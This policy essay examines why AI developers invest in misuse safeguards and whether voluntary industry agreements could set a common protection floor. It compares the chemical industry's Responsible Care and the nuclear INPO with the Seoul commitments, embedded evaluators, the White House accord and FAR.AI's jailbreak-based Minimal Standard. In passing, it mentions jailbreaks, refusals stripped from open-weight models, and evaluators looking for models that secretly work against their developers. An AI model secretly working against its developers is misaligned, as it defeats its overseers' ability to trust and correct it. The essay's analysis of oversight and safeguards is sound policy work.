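Large customers don't seem to be the main reason either. A bank may want a model that resists jailbreaks so that strangers can't misuse its chatbot, and the same engineering can help stop people from using the model to make weapons. But businesses that use Claude have mostly complained about wrong refusals and stored data, and those complaints push Anthropic toward weaker safeguards.

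That leaves the values of staff and founders, which probably explain Anthropic's biological safeguards better than the other motives do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Karnofsky thinks the company's models wouldn't have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like its scaling policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. If he is right, a public commitment can turn some employees' concern into work by the whole company. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work was the best use of so much effort.

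Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is acting on its values or in its own interest. In October, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for giving up its commitment to slow down or stop, among other things. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the "crazy aggressive" biology filters and the delay of Mythos. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. thezvi accepts that the decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

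Concern for strangers gives a developer a reason to spend money on safeguards even if it would bear only a small share of an attack's harm. But those safeguards may protect few strangers if attackers can switch to a rival's model. So if values explain Anthropic's spending, its staff must also believe that many attackers won't find an equal substitute, that delaying attackers is valuable, or that rivals will copy its safeguards. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its new shareholders may care less about these benefits. Those who bought shares only to make money can now press the company to spend less on protecting strangers.

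## Can developers agree on a common level of protection?

Anthropic promises to do more if its rivals do the same, but admits that it often can't tell what they are doing. An agreement could set one level of protection for all developers and give each company a way to check on the others. Other industries have tried this, with results that varied widely, and AI developers have signed several agreements since 2023.

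### When groups manage without compulsion

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to provide a public good unless somebody rewards the members who contribute or punishes those who don't. Small groups do better, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice when someone stops contributing. A group can also succeed if one member values the good enough to provide most of it alone, or if the group offers other benefits only to those who contribute. The American Medical Association, for example, lobbied for all doctors but gave only its members its journal and help with malpractice suits.

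A company that gets an association's lobbying for free has little reason to join and accept its rules. Jennifer Nash studied American trade associations and found that they imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Judging by the polls, AI developers now fit that description.

Frontier developers meet Olson's first condition because there are only a handful of them. Whether any of them has a large enough stake depends on how badly a disaster would hurt that developer. Developers do worst on visibility, because outsiders can see whether a model refuses a question but not how well its developer monitors accounts.

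The economist Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government can force countries to comply, so a treaty works only if each country is better off inside it than outside. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive.

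The game between developers A and B shows how large a penalty or reward must be to get B to install a safeguard. If each unit of help denied to attackers is worth $750,000 a year to each company, B gains $2.5 million by installing the safeguard alongside A and $3.75 million by leaving it to A. A members-only benefit worth more than $1.25 million a year would get B to install it. If each unit is worth $500,000, B loses $5 million by installing the safeguard too and gains $2.5 million by leaving it to A, so the benefit would have to exceed $7.5 million.

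If members share warnings about new jailbreaks only with each other, outsiders have a reason to join. But until they do, their models are easier to misuse, and attackers will go to the weakest model. It would be better to share safety information with everyone and reserve other benefits for members, such as cheaper insurance or access to certain customers.

The threat of regulation can also sustain a voluntary agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled an industry that will face a pollution tax unless it meets a target for total emissions. They found that some firms have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. Because the target applies to the total, the willing firms can cut enough to make up for the rest. A willing AI developer can't make up for a careless one in this way, since it can only guard its own model.

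### Responsible Care

After the Bhopal disaster, large American chemical companies realized that they could do little on their own to win back the public. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Their trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

The codes described what companies should do without specifying how much they had to achieve. A company could meet the pollution code by redesigning its production or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled a company for falling short.

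King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. The paper identified two ways a scheme without penalties can fail. In adverse selection, the worst companies join to hide their poor performance behind the group's good name. In moral hazard, members adopt the rules on paper but skip the expensive work.

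The study used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, it weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. The study then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size and line of business.

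The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, as Olson's theory would predict, but they also polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than nonmembers, and in one of their two analyses members improved more slowly.

Comparing members with nonmembers can mislead, though, because companies that struggle to cut pollution may be the ones that join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join, its Louisiana plant would join too, but that pressure shouldn't otherwise affect emissions in Louisiana. Their data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001.

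They found that the program did not reduce pollution on average. In some analyses, members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and number of employees, rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting that measure by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year's progress. A small group of plants improved because of the program, but a much larger group got worse.

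The association later strengthened the program. In its reply to the research, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry mentioned a new mandatory security program with third-party checks. The two studies end before these changes, so they can't show whether the stronger version worked.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They fund it themselves, and senior utility executives sit on its board. Unlike the chemical association, INPO sent inspectors into every plant. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney describes the inspectors as experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems.

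The industry's safety record then improved a lot. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996), unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* includes an account of INPO's work in which workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents are both a seventh of their 1980s levels.

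These figures are weaker evidence for INPO than the pollution studies are against Responsible Care. Much of the data comes from the industry, and because every operator joined, there are no nonmembers to compare with. The government also tightened its safety rules after the accident. Jeff Place of INPO gives utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. Safer nuclear plants are also often more profitable. The share of possible output that plants were able to supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, according to PNNL, a US government laboratory. Better misuse safeguards, however, don't increase sales and usually turn some customers away.

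Still, INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked:

- **Inspection.** INPO's staff could see for themselves whether an operator was careless, while the chemical association relied on what its members wrote about themselves.
- **A regulator behind it.** INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.
- **A cost of staying out.** According to Devanney, it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that didn't belong to INPO.
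- **Shared liability.** American law makes the owners of nuclear plants pay toward the damage if any one of them has a serious accident, so each has money at stake in the others' safety.

Delmas and Keller (2005) note that most voluntary environmental programs have no explicit penalties for free-riders, and *Calling all volunteers* adds that participants are less likely to free-ride when a program can monitor members and enforce its rules. King's article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concludes that effective programs rely on pressure from activists or the threat of government regulation, and often on outside inspectors.

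### What AI developers have agreed

AI developers have made four main agreements that could raise everyone's safeguards. The table describes them as they stood in early December 2026.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What they agreed to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later joined by others including Amazon and Meta | Share information about threats and weaknesses, and develop common ways of testing models | Nobody outside |
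| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and stay below the risk limits in it | Each company itself |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | The evaluators |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor each company chooses |

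Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed an agreement in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. If one member finds a jailbreak that works on several models, the others can fix theirs before attackers use it. The forum has also worked on biological risk, including a common classification of the tests that measure it. Companies that test in the same way can compare results, which makes it easier to see who is lagging. But the 2025 agreement covers information sharing and sets no minimum level of protection.

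Under the **Seoul commitments**, which came out of an international summit in South Korea, each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. As in Responsible Care, the companies set their own targets. By Williams and Freund's count, 12 companies had frameworks like Anthropic's, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing similar. The commitments include no penalty for failing to publish one. Anthropic signed them and still dropped its implied promise to pause.

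**The September pledges** go furthest in letting outsiders see what a developer does. Amodei proposed in an essay that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may disclose what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

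But METR is the only evaluator with that much access. SecureBio is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. It does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. SecureBio, the evaluator best qualified to judge the safeguards against biological weapons, is therefore less independent than METR.

OpenAI announced its version on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

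The evaluators' access is narrower than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, welcomes the program and its choice of partners. He thinks it may satisfy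 the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge.

Most of this work also has little to do with attackers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behavior, and the other two firms will study models during training. OpenAI has good reason to start with these projects after the break-in at Hugging Face. But none of the four appears to have the job of testing how well OpenAI stops users from getting help with a weapon.

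The pledges could still help developers trust one another. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it examined misuse safeguards at both, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping its pledges, without revealing how either company's safeguards work.

The White House accord covers more companies and names the relevant dangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the internal controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although its text says the measures might eventually become law. It establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so different auditors could approve quite different levels of protection.

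CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the accord's signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Anthropic and OpenAI have already named outside evaluators, but the other four companies don't appear to have announced auditors under the accord. It is unclear from the White House's summary of the meeting whether the minimum standards will be the same for all six. If each company writes its own, the accord will resemble the early version of Responsible Care, but with outside auditors.

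The threat behind the accord is also weak, because the signatories know that President Trump has resisted new AI rules and wants companies to police themselves. But state governments are suing OpenAI over its security failures, and a company that ignored a promise made at the White House might find it harder to defend itself in court.

### A published minimum standard

To agree on a common floor, developers would need to define adequate protection. FAR.AI, the research organization where Timm and colleagues measured how unevenly developers guard their models, has published a definition called the Minimal Standard. A model passes if none of a known set of jailbreaks, alone or in combination, can reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The first version covers 67 techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and testers try a sample of them.

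This standard avoids several weaknesses of Responsible Care. It measures how well the protection works, whereas Responsible Care's codes listed management practices. Outsiders can run the test without the developer's cooperation, so a company can't pass by grading itself. The standard also requires relatively little of developers, since several already use publicly described defenses that would meet it.

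The standard sets a deliberately low floor. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't guarantee security, and the first version leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. A customer or a journalist might read too much into a pass, and a developer might stop improving once it passed. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which would help with both problems.

A low common standard can still do a lot of good. In the example with A, B and an open model at 70 units, once A has guarded its model, B has to remove only about a quarter of its own model's help to cut what an attacker can get from 95 units to 70. Raising B's protection to A's level would add nothing against an attacker who can use the open model, though it would still protect against novices who can't. So it's more urgent to get every closed developer to meet a modest standard than to strengthen the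 protections of the best ones.

### The developers outside

In the same example, no floor for A and B can take an attacker below 70, which shows the limit of any agreement among closed developers. The companies behind the strongest open-weight models are mostly outside these agreements. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but GLM-5.3 still refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign at Seoul, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord.

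A jailbreak test wouldn't mean much for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their refusals after downloading them, so the useful question is whether the developer should release the weights at all. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. For example, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing in 2025, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

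One proposal is to release models in tiers. A developer would have to meet stricter conditions as its model became more capable, and might eventually give the weights of the most dangerous models only to verified users for approved purposes. This is less secure than keeping a model closed, because a verified user could still leak the weights. But a leak would probably take time, and a short delay is most of what any safeguard can provide against an attacker willing to switch to another model.

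Open-weight developers have their own reason to accept a standard. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that one serious misuse could end openness altogether. If governments responded to an attack involving a DeepSeek model by banning open releases, the ban would also hurt Moonshot. However, a Chinese developer may reasonably doubt that its government would impose a ban over an attack in another country.

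Four things outside the industry could bring them in:

- **Hosting platforms.** Most people download open models from sites such as Hugging Face, which carries thousands of versions with the refusals already removed. A platform could refuse to host those, or new models that haven't met a release standard. Skilled attackers would find copies elsewhere or remove the refusals themselves, so this would mainly stop novices.
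- **Chips.** The US government could allow developers that meet a release standard to rent better chips, much as the Montreal Protocol reserved trade for its members. But better chips would also help them build stronger models, which could shorten the lag that protects people in the meantime.
- **Talks between governments.** The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Neither would need to trust the other's companies much to agree on tests that both can run on a published model, since anyone can download it and check.
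- **Law.** The European Union's voluntary code of practice advises developers of open and closed models alike to adopt core safety measures before release, and helps them comply with its AI Act. Its influence depends on how much a developer wants European customers.

### Competition law and the advantage to incumbents

American competition law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even with good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred members of an engineering society from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defense, holding that an industry can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

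King and Lenox point to antitrust laws as one reason the chemical association didn't punish its members. Some forms of cooperation between AI developers carry much more legal risk than others. In 2014 the two federal agencies that enforce these laws said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause a problem, which should cover much of what the Frontier Model Forum does. An agreement by the leading companies to delay their next models, or to stop doing business with a careless rival, would be much harder to defend. INPO could leave punishment to the regulator and the insurers. AI developers could also adopt FAR.AI's standard one at a time, without any agreement between them.

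The other objection is that big companies will write rules that suit themselves. This has happened with safety standards before. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a new safety device for boilers. People connected with the market leader helped run the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In 1971 they arranged an official letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and the market leader's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982.

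An AI standard could do similar damage without anyone cheating, because many of the costs are the same for small and large developers. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $50 million. Applying the standard only to models near the frontier would spare most small developers, who don't train models that capable.

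Open-weight developers have more reason to worry about a common standard. If it required developers to monitor users or ban them, open-weight developers couldn't comply however much they spent, and the closed developers who helped write it would lose their cheapest competitors. Whether the protection would justify that loss depends on how dangerous the model is, and people who don't sell a rival product should judge that. A standard based on each model's measured danger would be fairer than one that required particular safeguards, and open-weight developers would be more likely to accept it if they had a say in drafting it.
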